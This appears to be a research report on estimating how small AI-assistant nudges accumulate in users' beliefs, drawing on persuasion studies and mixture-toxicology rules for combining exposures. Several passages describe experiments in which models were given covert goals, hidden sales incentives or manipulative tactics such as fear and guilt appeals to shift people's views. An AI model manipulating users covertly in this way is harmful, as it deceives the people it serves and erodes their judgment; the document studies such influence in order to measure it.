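In both collections, more than 90% of requests to explain someone's behaviour or judge whether something was right were requests for an answer, not just for considerations to weigh. So when users ask a question that bears on a belief like trust, they are nearly always inviting the assistant to take a position.

Data donation gets closer to ordinary use. Participants download their own chat history and upload it to a research tool. Fifty-two people in the United States donated 140,834 messages this way, dating from December 2022 to August 2026. With each person's history, the researchers could track change over time, and they found that the share of oracle requests rose fairly steadily. The tool accepted exports from both ChatGPT and Claude, so it covered a combination of products that neither developer could have covered from its own logs. Donated chat histories would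 still leave out the AI summaries that appear above search results.

The drawback is that few people donate their histories, and none of those who did were light users. Of 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. All 52 had held more than 50 conversations with a chatbot, and the heaviest 5% of them amounts to two or three people. Fifty-two histories are enough to show that the counting works, but not to estimate the tail of heavy users that the table of invented numbers above depends on.

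Donors sent the researchers only the labels that the tool's coding model had assigned, not the conversations. This protects privacy, but nobody can later code the messages for a different belief, so an evaluator interested in trust has to add codes for it before the first upload. Donors also saw a report on their own use, after which 19 of the 52 said they meant to rely less on AI for judgments and decisions. In a study of drift, showing participants such a report midway would change the exposure being measured, so they should get it at the end.

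A questionnaire doesn't work well here, although it would be much easier than collecting logs. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent kind of request. Asking the AI to make a decision was the most common kind overall, but it ranked fourth in what donors reported. Questionnaires are still needed to find out which other products a person uses, since no single log contains that.

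Cheng and colleagues also coded messages from a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people had been assigned at random to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. People sent about 94 messages each, so the affirming and challenging chatbots each received roughly one more oracle request per person over the three weeks than the balanced one. The effect is small, but replaying old questions to two releases would miss effects of this kind, because a replay holds the user's side of the conversation fixed and a new release may change what people ask.

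### Measuring pushes with short experiments

To estimate drift, the evaluator needs a count of exposures and an estimate of the push from each group of nudges. A single slightly slanted answer has too small an effect to measure, so participants can instead read 20 answers from the same group in one sitting. If each answer shifts a participant's beliefs by 0.005 SD, the total shift is 0.10 SD, which a trial can detect with about 1,570 people in each trial arm. Dividing the measured shift by 20 gives the average push per answer, provided that the effects of the 20 answers add up within the sitting.

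Asking each participant about many separate claims also helps. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 people each rated 24 claims from 0 to 100, read an AI reply about each, and rated it again. The researchers varied how much evidence the reply contained and how sure it sounded. Replies with more citations, facts and statistics moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than sparse ones. A neutral tone moved people 5.8 points further than a hedging tone, and an emphatic tone moved them 3.4 points further than a hedging tone.

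On these figures, coders should grade a calm, well-referenced paragraph as stronger than one that says "undoubtedly", even though they would naturally rank "undoubtedly" above a flat statement of fact. People who began with a weak opinion also moved further, which is why the table of steps lists people with no settled opinion as a vulnerable group.

Coders can also get the direction of a nudge wrong. Participants misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of trials, and in 19.3% they moved away from its position, more often when it hedged. So the evaluator should ask ordinary readers which way a sample of the replies leans, and average everyone's movement instead of assuming that people move in the coded direction.

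The experiment is better for comparing replies than for measuring the push of any one of them. People moved an average of 15 points towards the AI on factual claims and 11 on opinions, but nobody rated a claim twice without reading a reply in between. Some of that movement may come from being asked again. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so some of the movement there was also learning.

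### Why counting manipulative wording doesn't work

An evaluator who already has coded logs might avoid paying for an experiment by estimating the push from the manipulative language in them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this shortcut with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them one way. For some participants, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. A control group instead read cards that argued for one side.

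In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue when it had been told to use such cues, and 8.8% when it had only been given the goal. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did. Although the first version used cues more than three times as often, the researchers found no significant difference between the two in how often people changed their opinions, signed a petition or gave up part of their payment.

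People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, while disparaging outsiders and casting doubt on the person's surroundings were associated with more change. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. Still, a total that counts both fear and disparagement combines cues that appear to have opposite effects.

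This finding is limited because the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two effects are equal. Telling the model to manipulate made it better at strengthening people's existing views in the investment task and at reversing them in the supplement task, so cues may matter in some settings. But the study rules out assuming that each cue changes beliefs by a fixed amount. Manipulative cues still belong in the inventory, because deceiving or frightening someone is objectionable even if it fails, but they should be recorded in a separate column and not used to measure the strength of the influence.

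In the same study, results from India differed significantly from those from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a reason to measure pushes in every population where the product is used.

### Letting a model predict the shift

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether a language model could predict from a conversation how much it changed the person's beliefs. They had 1,035 people in the United States and United Kingdom ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In most conditions the assistant had a hidden incentive, either harmful, such as selling something, or benign. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

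The researchers first ran the transcripts through four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, which gave nine scores in total. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with the size of the belief change, but only weakly (0.14).

Asking models for the prediction directly worked better. Four models read the transcript and the person's first rating, then estimated the second rating. Their predicted shifts correlated with the actual ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Even the best model, GPT-4o, was only slightly more accurate than guessing the average shift for everyone. It was typically off by 20 points, while that guess would typically be off by about 22, the standard deviation of the actual shifts. Giving the models each person's demographics and personality scores made little consistent difference.

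For estimating aggregate influence, the average error matters more than the scatter, because averaging over thousands of conversations cancels out the scatter but not the bias. GPT-4o underestimated the shift by 1.3 points on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B overestimated it by 2.1 and 2.8 points, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was close to unbiased until the researchers added the personal profiles. If opinions on such a scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a nudge of 0.005 SD is an eighth of a point, so even GPT-4o's bias is about ten times as large as the nudge.

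Comparing predictions for two releases would remove any bias that applies equally to both. That would probably help with three of the four models, whose errors didn't differ significantly between experimental conditions. It might fail with Llama, whose errors were larger when the assistant's hidden incentive was harmful. All four models also did worst when the assistant had a benign incentive and used the person's profile to personalise its reply, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.54 when the incentive was harmful instead. The researchers suggest that more overt persuasion is easier to predict. If so, predictions will be weakest for slight, well-meant nudges, which make up most of an inventory.

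Newer models may well predict better. For now, researchers can sensibly use a model to rank the groups of nudges by likely push, then spend the experimental budget on the top groups and a few from the bottom to check the ranking.

### BeliefShift has no believers

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) is a benchmark that mainly measures how well a model tracks a simulated user's opinions. It contains 2,400 simulated relationships between a user and an assistant, each lasting 10 to 50 sessions. Human annotators wrote 960 of them and a language model generated the rest. The tested model reads a session and estimates what the user now believes, and most of the scoring compares that estimate with labels from human annotators. The user's beliefs follow a fixed schedule, so nothing the tested model writes can change them, and the benchmark can't replace human participants in measuring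 a model's influence.

One of the scores is supposed to capture resistance to drift. It uses the sessions in which the user meets no new evidence:

score = 1 − average of [(Δm · Δu) ÷ (|Δm| × |Δu| + ε)]

Here Δm is the change in the model's estimate since the previous session, Δu is the change in the user's labelled beliefs, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the user's beliefs stay the same, as they should in these sessions, Δu and the fraction are both zero, and the model gets a perfect 1 however much its estimate changes. If the labels do change a little, a model whose estimate changes by exactly the same amount scores close to 0. The seven models scored between 0.57 and 0.81, but we can't infer from those scores which of them would nudge a real person more.

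Myakala and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current models reinforce users' identities and make their beliefs drift. That doesn't follow, since the experiment included no users. They do list the simulated trajectories as a limitation and call for logs from real people.

Parts of the benchmark are still useful for building an inventory. A model that tracks a character's opinions accurately may be good for reading logs and noting what users say they believe. The annotators also used a record of every new fact that entered a session to distinguish changes of mind that followed evidence from those that didn't. An evaluator can add a column for new facts to the exposure record. If trust falls over a year, the evaluator can then check whether the replies behind the fall gave users reasons or only agreed with them.

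## Predicting the combined effect of different nudges: what mixture toxicology offers

An evaluator who has counted the nudges and estimated the effect of each group still needs a rule for combining the groups. Adding up the effects can't be right in general, because if eleven kinds of answer each change the minds of 10% of readers, the total is 110% of readers. Toxicologists had the same problem with chemical mixtures and adopted two other rules, which can give very different predictions from the same data.

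Toxicologists needed a rule for predicting combined effects because nobody can test every mixture separately, as the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk* (2019) points out.

### Dose addition and independent action

Dose addition treats every agent as a stronger or weaker version of the same thing. Suppose 10 milligrams of chemical A halve a hormone level, and so do 40 milligrams of chemical B. If both work in the same way, 5 milligrams of A supply half of the necessary dose and 20 milligrams of B supply the other half. In general, a mixture produces the chosen effect when

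c₁/EC₁ + c₂/EC₂ + … + cₙ/ECₙ = 1

Here c is the concentration of each chemical in the mixture, and EC is the concentration at which that chemical alone would produce the chosen effect. Toxicologists call each fraction c/EC a toxic unit.

The rule is to add the doses, not their effects. Five milligrams of A alone might lower the hormone by 25%, or by an amount too small to see. If A and B were the same chemical in two bottles, adding the doses would have to give the right answer, while adding the effects would give the wrong one whenever doubling the dose didn't exactly double the effect.

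Independent action is for agents that work in different ways, and it treats their effects as independent chances. If A affects 10% of a population and B affects 20%, then 90% escape A, and 80% of those also escape B. That leaves 72% unaffected and 28% affected. The general formula is

E = 1 − (1 − E₁)(1 − E₂) … (1 − Eₙ)

Each E is a share between 0 and 1, so the total cannot exceed 100%. The formula also works for beliefs on a continuous scale if each nudge closes a fixed share of the remaining distance between the user's view and the AI's position.

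A mixture shows *synergy* if its effect is stronger than the chosen rule predicts, and *antagonism* if it is weaker, so changing the rule can change the classification. In *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures*, Martin, Scholze and colleagues (2020) looked at 34 mixtures whose original researchers had used independent action. They classed 21 as synergistic by that rule, but only 8 by dose addition. An evaluator who reports synergy between two kinds of nudge has to say which rule they used.

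### How regulators add up phthalates

Regulators mostly use dose addition. The simplest version is the *hazard index*, which divides a person's exposure to each chemical by the level the regulator considers acceptable and adds the results. Three chemicals, each at 40% of its acceptable level, give an index of 1.2. Any index above 1 is a warning, even if exposure to every chemical is below its acceptable level.

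Another version uses *relative potency factors*, which convert each dose into the equivalent dose of one well-studied chemical. EPA's *Technical Support Document for the Cumulative Risk Analysis* (2025) does this for six phthalates, chemicals that make plastics flexible. All six can lower testosterone in unborn male rats. The agency pooled the rat experiments and estimated the dose of each phthalate that cuts testosterone by 40%. For dibutyl phthalate (DBP), the reference chemical, that dose was 149 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. For dicyclohexyl phthalate (DCHP) it was 90, so the potency factor of DCHP is 149 ÷ 90, or 1.66. Diisononyl phthalate (DINP) is much weaker, with a factor of 0.21. Taking in 10 micrograms of each of these three counts as taking in 10 + 16.6 + 2.1 = 28.7 micrograms of DBP. The agency then compares such totals with a harmful dose, allowing a safety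 margin.

The potency factors apply to only one effect. EPA left out a seventh phthalate that damages the liver, as the other six do, because it doesn't disrupt male development. The agency's scientific advisers recommended adding another effect, such as liver damage, but EPA declined, partly because the liver findings in animals may not apply to humans. Someone evaluating AI nudges would likewise need separate factors for each belief. Endorsing a user's suspicion of her sister might reduce her trust in other people much more than her trust in doctors.

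The factors also have to hold at doses other than those in the experiments. For DINP, DCHP and a third phthalate, EPA found that each chemical's factor was nearly the same whether testosterone fell by 5%, 10% or 40%. For butyl benzyl phthalate, EPA could calculate a factor only at 40%, and it judged that factor reasonable to use for smaller effects too. AI evaluators would have to extrapolate in the same way if they measured factors using twenty slanted answers in one sitting and applied them to two or three answers in an ordinary week.

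EPA had two advantages that an AI evaluator lacks. Urine samples from a national health survey let the agency estimate people's total exposure to five of the phthalates, whatever the source, but an evaluator has no comparable test for how many nudges a reader has encountered. The body also clears phthalates quickly, with half-lives of several hours, so the agency could concentrate on recent exposure, whereas nudges from last month may still affect a reader's beliefs.

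SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) reports that in January 2026 EPA determined that five of the six phthalates each present an unreasonable risk. In a statement on the evaluations, however, EPA said that none of the consumer products it had assessed caused unreasonable risk to consumers. The law it was working under left out food, food packaging, cosmetics and medical devices, so the agency could add up the chemicals properly and still be unable to assess some of their main sources.

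### The "something from nothing" experiment

In the best-known test of the two rules, *Something from "nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) used eight chemicals found in the environment that weakly mimic the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, parabens and the plant compound genistein. They measured the effect of each on genetically modified yeast cells that respond to oestrogen. Then they mixed all eight, using less of the more potent chemicals so that none could dominate the result.

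The mixture had a clear effect even though each chemical was well below both its *no-observed-effect concentration* and the concentration that produces 1% of the maximum response. With every chemical at half its no-observed-effect concentration, the response was up to 40% of the maximum.

Independent action can't account for this. It predicts that eight chemicals with separate effects below 1% have a combined effect of at most 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, and simply adding the effects gives at most 8%. Under dose addition, eight chemicals, each at half of a barely ineffective dose, act like four times that dose of a single chemical, which can easily be effective. Silva and colleagues found excellent agreement between the dose addition prediction and the result.

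The quotation marks around "nothing" in the title matter because each chemical may have had a small effect that the experiment missed. A no-observed-effect concentration is the highest one tested at which researchers see no difference from untreated cells, and a larger experiment might find a difference. A slightly slanted AI answer probably also has a small effect that a study could miss.

The result also holds in whole animals. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* (2005) reported that oestrogenic chemicals, each at a concentration that had no effect alone, produced an effect of more than 50% when combined. But both experiments combined chemicals that imitate the same hormone, the most favourable case for dose addition, so they don't show whether chemicals that work in different ways would also combine like this.

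### How often dose addition fails

Martin and colleagues collected 1,220 mixture experiments from about a decade of research, covering pesticides, metals, medicines and other chemicals. The original researchers had reported additive effects in 28% of them, synergy in 24% and antagonism in 19%. The review then re-examined 388 experiments that seemed to depart from dose addition, comparing the mixture dose that produced the effect with the predicted dose.

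In 65% of the 388 experiments, the actual dose was between half and double the predicted one, which the review counted as additive. Another 20% showed synergy and 15% antagonism. The 388 exclude most experiments whose researchers had already found additivity, so dose addition probably does better across the whole collection. When the review required agreement to within about 20%, only 19% of the 388 counted as additive. An AI evaluator who used the wider margin would count a prediction of 40 answers as correct if the real number was anywhere from 20 to 80.

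Some departures were much larger. Five parabens together blocked a hormone receptor at a hundredth of the predicted concentration, although comparable experiments with parabens had found no departure from additivity. Other cases have a known cause. Organophosphate insecticides block the enzymes that break down pyrethroids, another class of insecticides, which makes pyrethroids more toxic. An assistant could conceivably do something similar by persuading a user to stop checking its sources, which might not change any belief about other people but would remove a defence against nudges that do.

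Neither rule can predict this kind of enhancement from the separate effects. *The Cocktail Effects on the Acute Cytotoxicity of Pesticides and Pharmaceuticals* (2024) tested every combination of six substances on bacteria. The herbicide terbuthylazine had no acute toxic effect alone, but it made the mixtures containing it significantly more toxic, especially at low concentrations. A toxic unit calculation would have assigned it zero. A warm tone or a memory feature might similarly strengthen other nudges, so an evaluator shouldn't drop a feature from the study just because it moves no beliefs on its own.

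Interactions can also depend on the dose. *Considering the cumulative risk of mixtures of chemicals* (2012) describes pesticides whose effects on a salmon enzyme were additive at low concentrations and synergistic at higher ones. An experiment that packs a month of nudges into an hour might therefore show synergy that ordinary users never experience.

There is less evidence for large mixtures, since about 62% of the experiments in the review combined only two chemicals. *Mixture Risk Assessment of Complex Real-Life Mixtures* (2022) still described it as an open question whether dose addition holds for large numbers of chemicals at the levels found in human blood, and it outlined plans to test mixtures of up to 50. A month of chatbot use, with its many different nudges, seems closer to a mixture of 50 chemicals than to a mixture of two.

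### Twenty small nudges under each rule

Suppose a user meets twenty kinds of answer that lower her trust in other people, each at a tenth of the amount that would cause a visible shift alone. With that amount as the reference level, the hazard index is 20 × 0.1 = 2, so under dose addition she has had twice the amount needed for a visible shift. Independent action instead combines the effects that each kind of answer has alone. If each effect is exactly zero, the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0)²⁰ = 0, and her trust doesn't change.

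Regulators often encounter that zero. According to *Risk Assessment of Chemical Mixtures in Foods* (2026), they seldom use independent action directly because their reference doses are usually below those that produce an observable response, which leaves regulators with no effect to enter in the formula.

If each of twenty kinds of answer changes 1% of minds, the combined effect under independent action is 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%. A trial of one kind could easily miss a 1% change, so an evaluator who enters "no effect" for all twenty will predict 0% instead of 18.2%.

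Even the 18.2% figure depends on whether the different kinds of answer sway the same readers. The total is only 1% if all twenty kinds sway the same impressionable 1% of readers, and 20% if each sways a different 1%. Independent action assumes that a reader's response to one kind is unrelated to her response to another, which seems doubtful, since some people are easier to persuade than others.

To get a dose addition prediction for the same nudges, the evaluator needs to know how the effect grows with the dose. A common form for such a curve is

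share of readers who change their minds = dᵏ ÷ (1 + dᵏ)

In this formula, d is the dose relative to the amount that would change the minds of half the readers, and k is the steepness of the curve. Doubling a small dose roughly doubles its effect if k is 1, roughly quadruples it if k is 2, and increases it by only about 40% if k is 0.5. The table assumes that all twenty kinds of answer have the same curve and that each alone changes the minds of 1% of readers.

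| Steepness (k) | Dose addition | Independent action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 18.2% |

If k is 1, an evaluator can use either rule, and few affordable experiments could distinguish them. With a steep curve, dose addition predicts a large change in opinion where independent action predicts a modest one. With a shallow curve, dose addition predicts a smaller change than independent action does.

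Regulators regard dose addition as the cautious choice, and for chemicals it usually is. It predicted a stronger effect than independent action in 27 of the 34 comparisons that Martin and colleagues made. An AI evaluator can't assume the same for nudges, because if the first few answers do most of the persuading and later ones add little, the curve is shallow and dose addition will predict a weaker effect than independent action.

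### Signs, order, argument and units

Both formulas assume that all the agents push in the same direction. If 12 of the 20 kinds of answer lower trust and 8 raise it, each at a tenth of its reference amount, the hazard index is still 2. Subtracting the upward total from the downward total gives 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. But upward nudges may not undo downward ones, so it is safer to keep a separate index for each direction and test experimentally how the two combine.

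Both formulas also give the same total whatever the order. Researchers have rarely tested this with chemicals. Of the 1,220 experiments in the review, more than 99% gave all the chemicals at once, and only about three (0.25%) gave them one after another. Nudges in a conversation always come one after another, and someone who hears that her friend has lied before, and then asks what his vague text message means, may read the answer differently from someone who asks about the message first.

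The body has defences against chemicals, but a reader may also notice the nudging and move towards the opposite view. If the tenth slanted answer makes her suspicious, she may discount the previous nine, and a larger dose will then have a smaller effect than a moderate one. Dose addition fails when the dose-response curve rises and then falls, because the formula requires a single dose for each effect and two different doses can produce the same effect. Such reactions may not be rare, since participants in the experiment on AI replies and 24 claims described earlier moved away from the AI's position in nearly a fifth of trials.

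The most basic problem is choosing a unit of dose. A toxicologist can weigh a dose before giving it, but an evaluator could count answers, words, minutes of reading or slanted sentences, and each choice would give a different dose-response curve. Potency factors partly solve this. The evaluator picks one well-measured kind of answer as the reference, as EPA picked DBP. If 20 endorsements of a suspicion lower trust by 0.10 SD, and 40 omissions of an innocent explanation do the same, then an omission has a potency of 0.5. A user who meets 30 endorsements and 20 omissions has received the equivalent of 40 endorsements.

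Such a factor would not stay valid as long as a chemical one. DBP is always the same substance, but a new model release may word its endorsements differently, and the evaluator would then have to measure them again.

### AI as a "mental contaminant"

*The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) argues that AI systems regulators class as low-risk, such as recommendation feeds, predictive text and assistants, may act together like low-level pollutants of the mind. Šucha describes exposure by its frequency, duration and intensity, the diversity of systems, and the stage of life at which it occurs. He distinguishes additive accumulation, where the total is the sum of the individual exposures, from synergistic accumulation, where the exposures amplify one another, and threshold accumulation, where little happens until exposure reaches a critical level.

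The paper is a theoretical proposal with no new data. Parts of it would improve an exposure inventory, especially the columns for diversity of systems and stage of life. But Šucha gives no rule for combining the five dimensions into one dose, so two researchers could apply his proposal and rank the same users differently. He also concentrates on attention, emotional dependence, social connection, decision-making and identity, so researchers studying beliefs would have to work out the causal path themselves.

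The three patterns can overlap, as they do in the mixture that Silva and colleagues tested. The doses were additive, the joint effect was far larger than the sum of the separate effects, and each chemical was below the level that produces a detectable response. The patterns become separate hypotheses only once a researcher specifies whether "additive" refers to doses or to effects. Šucha also presents the claim that cumulative effects exceed the sum of individual exposures as a general lesson of environmental health. But only a minority of the chemical mixtures that Martin and colleagues re-examined had effects greater than dose addition predicts.

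To his credit, he says what would count against each of his hypotheses. For example, the hypothesis about dependence on AI for decisions would be weaker if people who delegate heavily in some areas decide just as well in others. He also admits that people interact with technology consciously, unlike someone who breathes polluted air. But his tests only measure whether AI use has an effect at all. None of them compares the three patterns, so the results could all support his hypotheses and an evaluator still wouldn't know how to combine the effects of two nudges.

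His research plan doesn't fill the gap either. He would first check whether people with more AI exposure differ from others after controlling for demographics. This comparison can't separate the effects of AI from the reasons people use it. He also suggests simulating whole populations to avoid waiting decades for results. But a simulation needs a rule for combining exposures before it can run, so it can show what follows from dose addition or synergy but not which is true.

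### Two experiments that could identify the rule

A *factorial* experiment is the simpler way to look for interactions. The evaluator randomly assigns people to read 20 endorsements of a suspicion, 20 omissions of an innocent explanation, both, or neither. Neutral answers fill the gaps, so that everybody reads 40 answers. Invented results might look like this, as changes in trust in SD:

| | No omissions | 20 omissions |
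|---|---|---|
| No endorsements | 0 | −0.05 |
| 20 endorsements | −0.10 | −0.20 |

The separate effects add up to −0.15 SD, so the combination has lowered trust by 0.05 SD more than their sum. Half of the people who read both kinds should read the endorsements first and the other half should read the omissions first, which also tests whether order matters.

Detecting an interaction requires a large sample because the estimate contains the noise of four group averages instead of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of d SD, the evaluator needs about 31.4 ÷ d² people in each group. For 0.05 SD, that is about 12,600 per group, or 50,000 in total. Questioning people beforehand as well would reduce the total to about 18,000 if their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8.

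The result still wouldn't identify the rule. If the curve is steep, 20 endorsements might lower trust by 0.10 SD and 40 might lower it by 0.30, so endorsements would seem to have synergy with themselves. The evaluator can check for this by adding a group that reads 40 endorsements. Toxicologists have often skipped such checks. Of the experiments Martin and colleagues collected, 92% of those that tested each chemical at one dose and then combined those doses reported departures from additivity, compared with 62% of those that varied the total dose of a mixture with fixed proportions.

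That second design, the *fixed-ratio* experiment, can separate the two rules. The evaluator first measures a curve for each kind of nudge alone. Suppose trust falls by 0.10 SD after 15 endorsements, after 30 omissions, or after 60 gloomy generalisations about human nature. The evaluator then mixes the three in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so that each supplies a third of the dose. A report for the UK's Food Standards Agency recommends such balanced mixtures as an efficient test, because every component has an equal opportunity to contribute.

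Dose addition predicts that 5 endorsements, 10 omissions and 20 generalisations will together lower trust by 0.10 SD. To get the independent action prediction, the evaluator looks up the effect of each of those smaller amounts alone. If each lowers trust by only 0.01 SD, the prediction is a fall of about 0.03 SD. A measured fall close to 0.10 SD would support dose addition, and one close to 0.03 SD would support independent action. If each smaller amount lowers trust by 0.033 SD instead, the curves are straight and both rules predict a fall of about 0.10 SD. The experiment can't distinguish them in that case.

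The evaluator should also vary the total number of answers while keeping the ratio fixed. If the fall of 0.10 SD takes 70 answers instead of 35, the toxic units add up to 2. That indicates antagonism, though 2 is at the edge of the range the chemical review counted as additive. If the same fall takes 10 answers, the toxic units add up to about 0.3, which indicates synergy.

Factorial analysis and dose addition work well together. *Analysis of individual and combined estrogenic effects of bisphenol, nonylphenol and diethylstilbestrol* (Mao, Song and colleagues, 2019) used both to study three chemicals in young rats. People don't encounter balanced mixtures in practice, and the proportions may affect the result, so *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays* (Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2012) tested up to 17 chemicals in both balanced and unbalanced mixtures.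 An AI evaluator could use users' logs to set the proportions for an unbalanced mixture of nudges, and include both reassuring and alarming answers.

Telling 0.10 SD from 0.03 SD takes about 3,200 people in each group. Testing four amounts of each kind of nudge and four amounts of the mixture, plus a control group, takes 17 groups, or about 54,000 people. Questioning people beforehand would reduce this to about 20,000. An evaluator who can't afford that should begin with the curve for endorsements alone, which takes five groups and about 5,800 people if they are questioned beforehand. If that curve is nearly straight, and a smaller check on the other kinds of nudge shows no sign of a bend, the choice between the two rules matters little, and the rest of the budget is better spent on testing order and nudges that push in opposite directions.

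## Adding up over time: decay, saturation and feedback

Dose addition and independent action treat the nudges a user receives as if they all arrived at once. In practice the nudges arrive over months, and in between she forgets some of what she read, hears other views, or goes back to her old opinion. How much her beliefs change overall depends on how much of last week's change remains when this week's nudges arrive.

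### The carry-over model and its ceiling

The simplest model needs two numbers. The weekly push, p, is the combined effect of one week's nudges on the belief. The weekly retention, r, is the share of any drift that remains a week later. Then

drift next week = r × drift this week + p

A user who starts with no drift has p after the first week, p + rp after the second, and p + rp + r²p after the third. After n weeks the sum is

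drift = p × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

As long as r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the drift levels off at

ceiling = p ÷ (1 − r)

At the ceiling, the user loses as much drift each week as she gains.

Chemicals build up in the body in much the same way. Suppose someone takes in 10 micrograms of a chemical every week and excretes 2% of the amount in her body each week. That amount rises until it reaches 500 micrograms, when she excretes as much as she takes in. If she excreted 20% a week, it would level off at 50 micrograms. This is why phthalates, which the body clears quickly, never accumulate much, while some PFAS, industrial chemicals that take years to leave the body, can reach high levels from small daily doses.

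The same contrast in beliefs, with a weekly push of 0.01 SD, looks like this:

| Weekly retention | Drift after 8 weeks | After 1 year | Ceiling | Time to lose half once the nudges stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.042 SD | 0.050 SD | 0.05 SD | 3 weeks |
| 0.98 | 0.075 SD | 0.325 SD | 0.50 SD | 34 weeks |

The two ceilings differ tenfold, but after eight weeks the drifts differ by only 0.033 SD. A trial would need about 14,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, or about 5,200 if the evaluator also questions them beforehand. A small result from a short trial is therefore hard to interpret. For example, the 0.034 SD that Kalla measured after eight weeks of covert argument fits a ceiling of 0.04 SD if retention is 0.80, and 0.23 SD if retention is 0.98.

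Measuring retention separately is much cheaper. An evaluator can give people one strong push, such as an openly persuasive conversation that shifts beliefs by 0.36 SD, and question them again eight weeks later. About 0.06 SD would remain if weekly retention were 0.80, and 0.31 SD if it were 0.98. About 260 people in each group would be enough to distinguish the two. However, the effect of an argument people noticed may fade at a different rate from that of a slant they didn't.

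### How much survives a month

Most of what researchers know about retention comes from experiments of this kind, with one conversation and a later survey. Early evidence suggested that the effects hardly fade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was undiminished two months later. With retention that close to 1, the carry-over model puts no useful ceiling on drift, which grows in proportion to time.

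Changes in political opinions were less durable. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in the United Kingdom with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that argued for one side. The researchers measured durability only in the first experiment, by recontacting people who had talked to GPT-4o. In one set of conversations the effect fell from 8.8 points to 3.2 after a month, and in another from 9.0 to 3.8, so 36% and 42% remained. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each week, weekly retention was about 0.79 to 0.82.

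Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The message had a smaller effect at first, 6.1 points, but 3.0 points remained a month later, almost as much as after a conversation. An evaluator who compared the two formats only on the day would have overestimated conversation's advantage a month later. The one-month estimate for the message is fairly imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 4.5 points.

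*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, puts the immediate shift at around 2 to 3 points out of 100. The researchers surveyed the participants again more than a month later, and 84% of the participants responded.

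The obvious way to measure persistence is to compare the two groups again at follow-up. For candidate preference, the remaining effect was 26% of the original, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. For voting intentions, the effect on the probability of voting for Harris was 3.1 percentage points on the day and 3.0 at follow-up, while the effect on voting for Trump went from 2.2 points to 0.04. It's unlikely that one effect persisted almost completely while the other vanished. The surviving effects were probably too small to measure reliably with a sample of this size.

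Lin and colleagues had planned for this. In their simulations, comparing groups detected the later effect only 41% of the time, even in studies that could usually detect the immediate one. Their main analysis instead measured how much of each person's change remained at follow-up. They found that 34% remained, or 25% if everyone who didn't respond had gone back to their original view. This method detected persistence in 85% of the simulations, but it gives only a correlation, because it includes every change people made during the conversation, even second thoughts unrelated to the chatbot's arguments. The researchers think such confounding is unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. I would still give more weight to the randomised comparison by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, though the two answers are reassuringly close.

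It is unclear why conspiracy beliefs should stay changed when political opinions don't. Perhaps someone who has seen a piece of evidence refuted has little reason to return to it, whereas news and friends keep reinforcing people's earlier opinions about taxes or candidates. If so, an evaluator can't apply a retention figure measured for one belief to another.

These figures also don't cover nudges that users fail to notice. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). An unnoticed nudge could last longer because users don't argue with it, but it could also fade faster if they give it little thought.

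### Did moral judgments keep shifting?

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments grew over the following two weeks instead of decaying. If that were right, retention would be above 1 and drift could increase even after exposure stopped.

Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After four of the ratings, they spent five minutes discussing the case with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. After the other four, they chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven of them rated the same cases again two weeks later.

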